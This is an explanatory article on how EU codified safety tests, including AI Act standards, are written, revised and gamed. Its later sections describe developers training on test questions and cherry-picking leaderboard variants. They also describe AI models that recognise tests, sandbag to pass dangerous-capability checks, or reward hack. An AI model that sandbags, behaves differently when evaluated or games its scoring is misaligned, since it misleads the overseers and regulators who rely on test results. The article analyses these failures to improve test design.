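# Revising or withdrawing a codified AI safety test once it can be gamed

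## What a codified test is and what it means to game one

A codified test is a test method, with or without a pass mark, that a standard, law or official code prescribes so that the result has legal effect. Governments use such tests to help decide which cars, phones, building materials and, increasingly, AI systems may go on sale. A test no longer serves this purpose well when a product can do well in it without being safe.

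The EU's test of how much radio energy a mobile phone sends into the trunk of the body is an example. *Exposure to mobile telephones carried close to the body* (2019), a notice from the French health and safety agency ANSES, reports that until 2016 manufacturers could run the test with the phone anywhere from 0 to 25 mm from the body, and that most phones passed at 15 mm. But people carry phones in jacket pockets, and when a French regulator measured nearly 300 phones in contact with the body or 5 mm from it, a large share exceeded the legal limit.

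### The parts of a test

A test with a pass mark has four parts. The property of interest is what the law is meant to ensure, which for a phone is that it does not harm the person carrying it. The procedure is what the laboratory does, and the metric is the quantity it records. The pass mark is the value that separates a pass from a fail.

*What is SAR?*, by ANFR, the French radio regulator that made those measurements, describes the test for phones. The metric is the specific absorption rate (SAR), which is the power that body tissue absorbs, in watts per kilogram. The pass mark is 2 W/kg for the head and trunk and 4 W/kg for the limbs. For calls, the procedure uses a dummy head and two reference positions against the ear. For a phone in a pocket, it specifies which sides of the device to measure and at what distance.

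These parts sit in different documents with different owners. An EU directive states the safety objective, a European recommendation of 1999 and a French order of 2003 set the limits, and a technical standard, EN 50566, contains the procedure for trunk and limbs. So the test can become harder or easier while every legal limit stays where it was. The trunk limit was 2 W/kg when makers could measure at 25 mm, and it was still 2 W/kg after 2016, when the maximum distance fell to 5 mm. (The procedure was also stricter than life in one respect: ANSES points out that in ANFR's measurements the phones transmitted at full power throughout, which phones in use normally don't.)

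An AI test has the same parts. Suppose a regulator wants models to refuse to help people build weapons. The procedure might be to give the model a fixed list of 500 requests and grade its answers by a set rule. The metric might be the share of requests refused, and the pass mark 98%. A regulation could put all of that in an annex. It could instead name the metric and let the developer choose the requests, or it could require "appropriate" testing and codify nothing that a laboratory could run.

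Much of the codifying for the EU's AI Act will probably be of the looser sort. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, warns that the coming standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They would mainly require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they picked are suitable. That is sensible given how varied AI systems are, but it gives providers much the same freedom as the phone maker had to pick a distance, so a lot depends on how carefully anyone checks their choices.

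### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws of this kind have stated "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. A committee of experts then drafts a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission checks the text against the law and the request. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation.

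Citation gives the standard its legal force. From that date, a presumption of conformity applies, under which the law assumes that a product meeting the cited standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption can be rebutted, so the Commission slightly overstates it in its reply by describing makers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". In its public answers on AI standards, the European Commission says more precisely that public authorities bear the burden of disproving conformity.

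That burden is heavy because an inspector who suspects a product that passed has to show, with evidence from outside the test, that it still falls short of the law, while the maker holds a result the law recognises. The inspector's case is much simpler when the product fails the standard's own test. In 2023 ANFR ordered the iPhone 12 off the French market because it "exceeds the limit value of 4 W/kg", the limb limit in EN 50566, according to a Commission decision reproduced in Europalov (2025). There was no such ground for removing the older phones that did badly only at distances the rules had not required, and ANSES found in 2019 that some were still on sale.

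The presumption can also save the maker an outside examination. *CEN & CENELEC Report to EC EG RE#21* (Amirifar, 2025), a set of slides for the Commission's radio equipment experts, describes the cybersecurity rules for connected devices. A maker that fully applies the cited standards may assess its own product. Otherwise a third party must assess it. For devices that handle money, the Commission refused the presumption to one set of criteria on secure updates, so outside assessment became mandatory for products under that clause, however well designed they were. Manufacturers therefore have a good commercial reason to aim at the cited test.

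For the AI Act, this chain has only just begun to produce results. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, and doesn't set out how to measure a model. Test methods would belong in the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the Commission has also requested. The rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), which leaves some time to get those standards right.

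The Commission's request for standards leaves out the obligations specific to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of these models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption. They can still game an evaluation done under the code, but a regulator who distrusts the result does not have to overturn a presumption first.

### Four ways a test goes bad

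A test can fail without anyone gaming it, because some tests are wrong from the start. In September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2003* (2026) cited a standard for citizens' band radios but denied the presumption of conformity to products assessed under the performance criteria in one of its clauses. Those criteria were subjective, set no limits and included nothing a second laboratory could verify. The cybersecurity standards in Amirifar's slides had a cruder flaw in two clauses, which let a device's owner go without a password.

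Other tests become too easy. Suppose a standard requires 90% accuracy and, five years later, every system on the market reaches 99%. The products really have improved and a pass still means what it used to, but the test no longer separates good products from mediocre ones.

Sometimes a test stays the same after the conditions of use have changed. France argued that this had happened with phones in an objection that the European Commission published as *Formal Objection against EN 50566:2017* (2020). France said people now stream music, play games and pair their phones with headsets and watches, so the phone often sits in clothing, against or close to the trunk. AI standards can have the same problem. The Joint Research Centre warned that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

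Gaming a test means improving its result without a matching improvement in the property the test is meant to measure, whether or not this breaks a rule.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Raising the pass mark fixes a test that has become too easy, but it doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing, and it can make gaming worse. However, changed use and gaming both widen the test-to-use gap, the difference between a product's result in the test and its behaviour in ordinary use, so a wide gap doesn't prove gaming. The phone case involves both. Makers could pick the distance at which their phones passed, and over the same years people changed how they carried their phones.

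### Who games a test, and whether it is allowed

Measuring a phone at 15 mm when the standard permitted anything up to 25 mm was lawful optimisation. Volkswagen cheated by installing diesel software that recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions properly only during it. The distinction makes little difference to the person carrying the phone or breathing the air, but it determines what a regulator can do. The regulator can fine a company that cheated and order recalls without changing the test. If a company optimised within the rules, there is nothing to punish, and only changing the test will help.

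Either the developer or the model itself can game an AI safety test. A developer can train a model on the test's questions or close copies of them. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination, and it can also happen by accident when a developer collects text from the web that includes the test. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and these models may behave better in the test than in use. A model may also sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose. This would help it pass a test for dangerous skills, where a low score clears the model for release.

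Volkswagen's deception needed people to write and install the software. A model could learn a similar deception in training without anyone at the company choosing it or knowing about it. A rule that forbids companies to install a cheating device would fit that case poorly, because nobody would have installed one.

### Goodhart's law and a simple model

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy. The version that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is Goodhart's law. As a slogan it leaves out how much worse the measure gets, and a small model helps with that. Write

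*S = T + G*

where *S* is the score, *T* is the true property (the score the product would get if nobody had prepared it for the test) and *G* is the number of points gained by effort spent on the test alone. A regulator sees only *S*.

Suppose a developer's model has a true safety level of 50, the pass mark is 70, and the test is ten weeks away. A week of real safety work adds one point to *T*, while a week of test preparation adds three points to *G*. Ten weeks of safety work give a score of 60, which fails. To pass, the developer must spend at least five weeks on test preparation, so the safest model that can pass has a true level of 55. This can happen even if the developer isn't cynical, because test preparation raises the score three times as fast as safety work.

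Now let four products take the same test:

| Product | True property (*T*) | Test-only points (*G*) | Score (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| B | 65 | 4 | 69 |
| C | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| D | 50 | 28 | 78 |

With the pass mark at 70, A, C and D pass. B fails, although it is safer than C and D. The average true level is about 62 for all four products and about 61 for those that passed, so the test has made the market slightly less safe than no test would have. A buyer who picks the product with the top score gets D, the least safe of the four. If the regulator responds by raising the pass mark to 74, A fails too, and the average true level of C and D, the two that still pass, is 55.

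These numbers are rigged, of course, in that the least safe products do the most gaming. If *T* and *G* were unrelated and both followed a bell curve, an extra point of score would on average mean

var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*G*))

extra points of the true property, where var is the variance, a measure of how widely products differ. With no differences in gaming, that comes to a full point. If products differ as much in gaming as in safety it is half a point, and if the spread in gaming (the standard deviation) is three times as large it is a tenth. The score gets less informative but still points the right way. It reverses, as in the table, only when weak products game so much more than strong ones that the covariance of *T* and *G* is negative and larger in size than the variance of *T*. That isn't far-fetched, since a developer who would pass anyway has little reason to spend weeks on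 the test.

The model is crude in one respect that favours developers, because many kinds of preparation raise both terms at once. Training an AI model on a wide range of dangerous requests, for example, should improve both its score and its conduct in use. A rise in scores after a test becomes law is therefore weak evidence of gaming. To separate the two terms, someone has to measure the property in a way the developer did not prepare for, which is roughly what ANFR did by moving the phones closer.

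### Withdrawal and revision

In EU law, "withdrawing" a bad test can mean either of two acts by different bodies. The Commission can withdraw its citation of the standard, in which case makers may still use the standard but it no longer confers the presumption of conformity. Or the standards body can withdraw the standard itself, in which case its national members retire their own versions. Revision is a separate act in which the standards body amends or replaces the text, and the new version needs its own citation before it has the same legal effect. The Commission can't rewrite the standard. It told the Ombudsman that the standards bodies are responsible for technical content, and that its own power is to cite the result, cite it with restrictions (as with the citizens' band radios) or refuse to cite it.

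These acts can happen more than two years apart, as the phone standard shows. The revision, CENELEC's *EN 50566:2017/A2:2025* (2025), came out in October 2025 and cuts the measuring distance for body-worn devices from 5 mm to 0. The Commission cited the amended standard in September 2026 but delayed withdrawing the old citation until 7 March 2028 to give manufacturers time to adapt. For those eighteen months, a phone can earn the presumption under either version. CENELEC's deadline for retiring conflicting national standards is 31 October 2028.

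## How standards bodies write and revise an AI test, and how long it takes

In 2024, a harmonised standard took an average of about six years to get from the Commission's first work on a request to citation, according to the Commission's own evaluation of the system. *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a CEN-CENELEC paper for members of the European Parliament, breaks that time down by stage. The two standards bodies wanted to correct speakers at a parliamentary meeting in March 2026 who had put the average at eight years, and probably also to show how much of the delay the Commission is responsible for. The breakdown matters for a gamed test because changing a standard means repeating most of the stages of writing one.

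### From request to citation

CEN and CENELEC can't begin drafting the standard until the Commission has drafted the request, consulted on it and adopted it. Their Technical Boards, where every national member has a seat, decide whether to accept the request.

A technical committee then takes over. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. These bodies appoint individual experts to a working group, which writes the draft. The committee's chair must try for unanimity, then for consensus, and can let a majority decide only if both fail.

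The committee's complete draft goes to public enquiry, where the national bodies collect comments and vote on it. CEN's target timetable allows three months for the enquiry and another eight for the committee to work through the comments. A formal vote on the final text follows, after which nobody may make technical changes. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and every national body has to adopt it unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The Commission waits until then to make its final assessment and decide whether to cite the standard.

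| Stage | Who controls it | Average time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting, enquiry and vote | CEN and CENELEC, with checks by consultants for the Commission | 3.1 years for a European text, 4.4 for an international one |
| Submitting the published standard | CEN and CENELEC | 0.3 years |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | 0.9 years |

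CEN's timetable puts the start of the formal vote 23.5 months into a project, so drafting in practice runs most of a year late. CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage* permits some of this delay, since a committee may move its target dates once or ask for 39 weeks' grace. The last two stages have become faster since 2024. The Commission's part was down to 0.7 years in 2026, and the standards bodies now submit each standard when they publish it instead of in quarterly batches.

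CEN and CENELEC say they account for around half of the total time. By their own figures, their share is a little over half for a European text and nearly two-thirds for one that starts from an ISO or IEC standard. They also say the extra checks on harmonised standards are the main reason these take longer than ordinary ones. An ordinary European text takes 2.6 years to draft, about half a year less than a harmonised one, so the checks can explain at most that half-year of drafting time. For international texts the difference is 1.8 years, some of which may be spent adapting a document that wasn't written with EU law in mind.

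### Changing a standard after publication

If a laboratory finds that products can pass a published test by a trick, the quickest fix would be a corrigendum, a short correction that the committee's secretariat and chair can propose without a new enquiry. But CEN and CENELEC allow corrigenda only for errors that were introduced during drafting or printing and could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely, not for information that has gone out of date. A gamed test rarely contains that kind of error; the clause that let phone makers choose their measuring distance, for example, wasn't a misprint.

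An amendment can change the substance of a clause, but it must go through enquiry and approval as the first edition did, although the Technical Board can shorten the deadlines in urgent cases. A standard can have at most three separate amendments, and CEN-CENELEC prefer to publish a new edition instead. A committee that had to replace its test questions every year would use up its amendments in three years. It would then need a full revision, which reopens the whole text and sends it through enquiry again.

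The rules also require the committee to review each standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The committee can act sooner, but somebody has to propose the work and find experts to do it. If the committee has finished its programme, the Technical Board may have declared it dormant. A dormant committee remains responsible for its standards, but its secretariat has little to do beyond answering questions and reporting outside developments that might justify reactivating it.

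Since EU law changed in 2022, decisions to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard that the Commission requested have had their own voting rules, which CEN's *Voting policy* separates from the rules for other work. A vote to withdraw such a standard doesn't end the presumption of conformity, because the Commission decides whether to end it.

ISO gives a committee 18, 24 or 36 months to publish a new international standard, depending on the track the committee chooses, and reviews each standard at least every five years. When CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard as a European one, they can still change the test for Europe through a "common modification". A company selling worldwide may then have to run two versions of the test.

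Replacing a gamed test would take almost four years at the 2026 speed of drafting and citation, assuming that a revision takes as long as an average European text and that the Commission doesn't need to issue a new request. The published averages don't separate revisions from first editions. A committee that already agreed on the fix could finish in a little over a year: four weeks of national preparation, a three-month enquiry, up to six weeks for the committee to settle the next step, and 0.7 years at the Commission. The amendment that cut the phone-measuring distance to zero took about eleven months just to go from publication to citation.

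The estimate of about a year assumes the new procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. From late 2026, the formal vote lasts four weeks, and an enquiry can open with only the English text. From early 2027, direct publication after a positive enquiry becomes the default, and the committee holds a formal vote only if it has made technical changes. The new procedure therefore saves the most time on drafts that nobody wants to change. It will save only a few weeks on a disputed test, where some experts say the procedure is easy to game and others say the fix is too expensive.

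### Faster documents and what they lack

CEN and CENELEC also publish documents that need less agreement, such as technical specifications. National members vote on a specification once, over 12 weeks. Committees use specifications for technologies that are still changing, or when a planned European standard has failed to win enough support. Specifications may compete, so two committees could each publish a method for the same test. A committee must review each specification within three years.

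A workshop agreement has even fewer requirements. According to CEN-CENELEC's guide, *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024), a temporary group of people with a direct interest in the subject writes the text and approves it. The agreement can take the form of computer code, which would suit an AI test well, but the internal regulations exclude safety matters from workshop agreements.

CEN-CENELEC published 1,433 European standards in 2025, but only 73 technical specifications and 39 workshop agreements. The latter two are probably less common partly because they don't confer the presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act, only harmonised standards that the Commission has cited and common specifications that the Commission may write itself can do so. A developer who passes a test in a technical specification can show a regulator the result as evidence, but the regulator is free to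 find it unconvincing. If developers can game the test, though, the committee can replace it without taking a legal advantage away from anyone.

### The committee for the AI Act

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC formed in June 2021, writes the standards for the AI Act. The Commission requested them in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. It amended the request in 2025 to fit the Act's final text.

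The draft standards weren't ready when about a dozen officials reviewed them all in February 2025. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that the main problems were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut for quality management, but rejected it because its concept of risk differed from the AI Act's.

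In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

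If a committee skips the vote, CEN publishes the enquiry draft with only editorial changes. For the AI standards, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so it could publish a test even after a university or a rival company had pointed out that it was easy to game. CEN's rules forbid skipping the vote while a consultant's negative assessment remains unresolved, but the Commission is reviewing the AI standards with its own staff instead of consultants. If those officials notice that a test is bad, they can still refuse to cite the standard, which is a stronger safeguard than the vote.

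EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert recorded. The citation came almost three and a half years after the original request, compared with an average of 4.3 years for the same stages. The three months from adoption to citation were very quick. However, EN 18286 was a relatively easy case because it contains no test of a model, so a developer could follow every clause without learning how often its system gives a wrong answer.

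*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed some EU rules on AI. The legislators said that delays in standards and in national arrangements for supervision and assessment had made compliance harder than they expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the earlier of the two original dates.

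### The drafts that do concern testing

JTC 21 has separate drafts on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), bias (prEN 18283) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282), where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Other projects cover how to measure the accuracy of computer vision and language-processing systems. None of these had been cited when EN 18286 was. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286, it said that support for the Act on cybersecurity, risk management and logging was still to come. If the committee publishes the rest by its target of the end of December 2026, and citation takes the average 0.7 years, they would come into force in September 2027, less than three months before the first high-risk rules apply. If citation is as fast as it was for EN 18286, they would come into force in spring 2027.

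Outsiders know little about the current wording, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part and open a draft to comment only at the enquiry. The general approach is clearer. The Joint Research Centre has warned that the standards may leave providers to choose and justify their own metrics. There is a good reason to let them, which Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A miss rate that is tolerable in a system that moderates online content would be unacceptable in one that helps diagnose disease, so a standard for AI in general can't set one pass mark for both.

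The proposal has two layers. A general standard would define families of tests, for instance on how a system copes with unfamiliar data, and a separate profile for each sector would set the pass marks. A clinical profile could require a system to detect a minimum share of cases, while a rail transport profile would use the same tests with different limits. These profiles could be developed under the new regulation, which calls for the Commission to request further standards, without undue delay, for companies that must meet both the AI Act and a product law, but that means another round of drafting. Until the profiles exist, a provider may be choosing both the metric and the pass mark, and an assessor will have to judge whether the choice was honest.

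In a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, covered by Euronews (2025), Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, conceded that standards bodies tend to prescribe a process more than a result, which makes results harder to enforce. A system could carry the CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU law, and still be biased.

The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and any tests in it to be reproducible and objectively verifiable. These criteria would have ruled out the phone test, which left the choice of distance open. They also favour a fixed procedure that any laboratory can repeat, which is easy to prepare for, especially if the questions are public.

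Reproducibility is hard to apply to AI systems because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define it as the stability of a measured property under controlled variation. A laboratory would run the test many times, change the conditions within set limits, and report how much the result varied. Two laboratories could then ask different questions and still be running the same test, as long as their results agreed within a stated margin. That would make gaming much harder, but it is unclear whether the Commission's reviewers would accept such a test as "reproducible". Bisconti and Galisai would also have standards require developers to refresh their collections of simulated attacks periodically.

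### Standards and model releases

AI developers work to a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, two months after the Commission's request to JTC 21. By November 2025 it had released Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and Opus 4.5, or about one new generation every six months. At that rate, it would release seven generations in the time EN 18286 took to get from request to citation, and about twelve in the time an average harmonised standard would take. If repairing a gamed test took almost four years, Anthropic would release eight generations in that time.

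The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Act's standards apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and many of these don't use a chatbot model at all. A test also doesn't have to change whenever the product does, just as regulators don't rewrite the crash test for each new car. But a new AI model may have trained on material that includes the old test, so a fixed set of questions could stop working with any release. A company may also replace the model inside a high-risk system several times while the test for that system stays the same.

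Because products change often, Bisconti and Galisai would have the standard define in advance which changes require a new assessment. That would be useful after a model update, but the company would still repeat the same test, and passing it again would be uninformative if the test no longer works.

### Whether the process should be faster

The best argument for a slow process is that its result has legal effect. Once the Commission cites a test, companies design products around it and a regulator who doubts the outcome must disprove it, so a mistake has serious consequences. The flawed standards for cybersecurity and citizens' band radios had all passed through the standards bodies before the Commission restricted their effect. This suggests that the final assessment is worth the time it adds, which is most of a year. The 1.7 years spent preparing a request are harder to justify.

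Supporters of the present system also argue that a consensus process gives consumer groups, trade unions and small firms time to find out what a draft would do and to object to it. The EU funds some of this participation, giving the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year for standards work in all fields and the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000, according to the European Commission. But the Commission also reported that these groups count the length of the process, and the cost of taking part for so long, among their main difficulties. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for four years. A faster process that kept the enquiry but cut the waiting might help the same groups that supporters cite in defence of the slow one.

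The makeup of JTC 21 is hard to establish. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory had looked at the national bodies that work on AI and found, as Euronews reported, that corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The two counts cover different groups, so both could be right. Industry experts know best how to test their systems and how to pass a weak test. The Commission calls their central role reasonable, but their employers would benefit from a weak test.

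Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) opened an inquiry that September and also asked to inspect the Commission's documents. The Commission answered that it had no record of the affiliations, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the public's right to read the law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, unless it is in the official minutes.

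Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made that request public two days later in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions aren't binding. If a clause in an AI test turns out to be easy to game, the public currently has no reliable way to find out who asked for it.

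On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, the law behind the whole system. The proposal aims to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, admit other standards organisations to the work and make wider use of specifications from outside the system. It would also let companies use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity. Depending on the conditions, that could give the faster documents some of the legal weight they now lack, and so make them harder to withdraw.

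Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal. Small firms are warier, and their association, SMEunited, objected in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the plan could reduce small firms' part in standards to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December it joined two other groups in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which supports the aims and calls for stronger representation of small businesses. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, so JTC 21 will almost certainly finish its first standards on testing under the present rules.

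## How developers and AI models defeat a fixed test

The Commission has not yet cited a standard under the AI Act that tests how a model behaves, so nobody has had the chance to game one. The evidence on how developers and models might do so comes from public leaderboards and research benchmarks, where a good score brings publicity but no legal right to sell a product. Developers have gamed these tests even for that smaller reward, and AI models now often game them without being told to.

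### Training on the questions

Training a model on a test's questions and answers raises its score but may not make it better at anything else. It is hard to keep a test out of the training data. Deleting exact copies helps, but a paraphrase, a translation or a forum post about a question can teach the model the same answer.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from material that merely resembles the test. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates contestants' strength from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as they disclose.

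Researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up none, 30% or 70% of the training data. Each copy then answered ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 questions drawn from difficult Arena questions, and an AI judge compared its answers with a rival model's. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

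| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies' win rate doubled while their MMLU score fell slightly, so they had learned something about Arena questions but little about academic subjects. The gain may still be partly real, because MMLU is a poor measure of how useful a chatbot is in conversation, and someone who asks the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask probably did get a better model.

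LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and no human voters, is not Chatbot Arena. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but it is less reassuring about codified tests, which will probably look more like ArenaHard because the Commission's reviewers want tests that any laboratory can repeat.

New questions only partly protect a test, because some repeat old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena questions they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer with one month's questions can therefore prepare for some of the next month's, and a few developers had many questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

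A developer can also benefit from the test questions without training on them, for example by using them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to put in the training data. A search of that data for copied questions would then find nothing.

### Submitting the best of many variants

A developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena allowed this. Using records of 2 million votes and 243 models, Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the three months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten in the same period.

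This raises the score even if every variant is identical. Suppose they all have the true strength *μ*, and the luck of the votes adds an error with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *N* scores will on average be

*μ* + *m*(*N*) × *σ*

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve: about 0.6 for two draws, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The published margins of error in the paper's own trials imply a *σ* of about 11 points. So the best of 27 identical copies would beat its true strength by about 22 points, and the buyer would get exactly the same model as before.

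Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. They do, and with errors of this size, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. But that hardly rebuts the criticism, because picking the best of many scores works by selecting lucky errors.

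The two sides disagree more seriously about how much a developer can gain. The paper's simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, although another passage gives 50 points from twenty. LMArena replied that the researchers chose the simulation's spread arbitrarily and that the gain depends on it, as the formula above shows. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as visitors vote on the released model. That shrinkage depends on continued voting, but a developer who takes a codified test, files the certificate and starts selling gets no new results to correct a lucky one.

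LMArena also argued that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best model. This is partly right. When Singh and colleagues submitted two distinct versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck. By the variance formula for gaming given earlier in this reference, if variants differ as much in true strength as in luck, half the gain from picking the top scorer is real.

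Repetition matters even more when a test has a pass mark. A model with a one-in-ten chance of passing a noisy test by luck has a 94% chance of passing at least once in 27 independent tries. Where the law lets makers assess their own products, an outsider might never learn about the other 26 tries. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants to perhaps three at a time. LMArena planned a milder measure, which was to label scores that follow more than ten parallel private tests "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

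### Tuning to the format: the Llama 4 episode

When Meta launched Llama 4, it combined private testing with a different trick. It entered the Arena with an "experimental" version of Maverick, one of the new models, that the public couldn't download. That version went straight to second place with a score of 1417, as reported in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of its contests. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena ranked the downloadable version 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

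Tuning a model to a test's format makes its answers more appealing to graders, but can leave the model's knowledge and judgement unchanged. Automatic graders are biased towards certain kinds of answers. If a safety test's grading rule gives credit for answers that look like refusals, a developer can make answers look more like refusals without changing their substance.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental", though without explaining that the result didn't apply to the public version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that it was changing its own policies. Meta was in much the same position as the phone makers who measured at 15 mm, except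 that LMArena could start rewriting its rules within days.

There was also a question about the other benchmarks Meta had quoted. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, conceded that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could be accurate for the model that earned it, yet no customer could have a model with all of them. (Meta did deny the more serious charge of training on test questions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, put the uneven quality that users noticed down to early technical problems with running the model. That could explain some of the complaints, but not why the Arena had a different version.)

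Choosing a model for each test is an extreme case of choosing favourable settings. A developer may also decide how long the model can reason, which tools it has, or how many attempts count. These settings can change the score even though the model stays the same. This isn't deceptive if customers use the model with the same settings, but a standard that doesn't specify the settings can pass a configuration that no customer uses.

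### Models that exploit the scoring

In all these cases, a person at the company made a choice. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, can also find its own way to pass. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model meets the scoring criteria without doing the task as intended. The US standards agency NIST describes a form it calls solution contamination, in which an agent accesses information during the test that it wouldn't have in the real setting the test imitates. This makes the score wrong even if the developer kept test material out of the training data.

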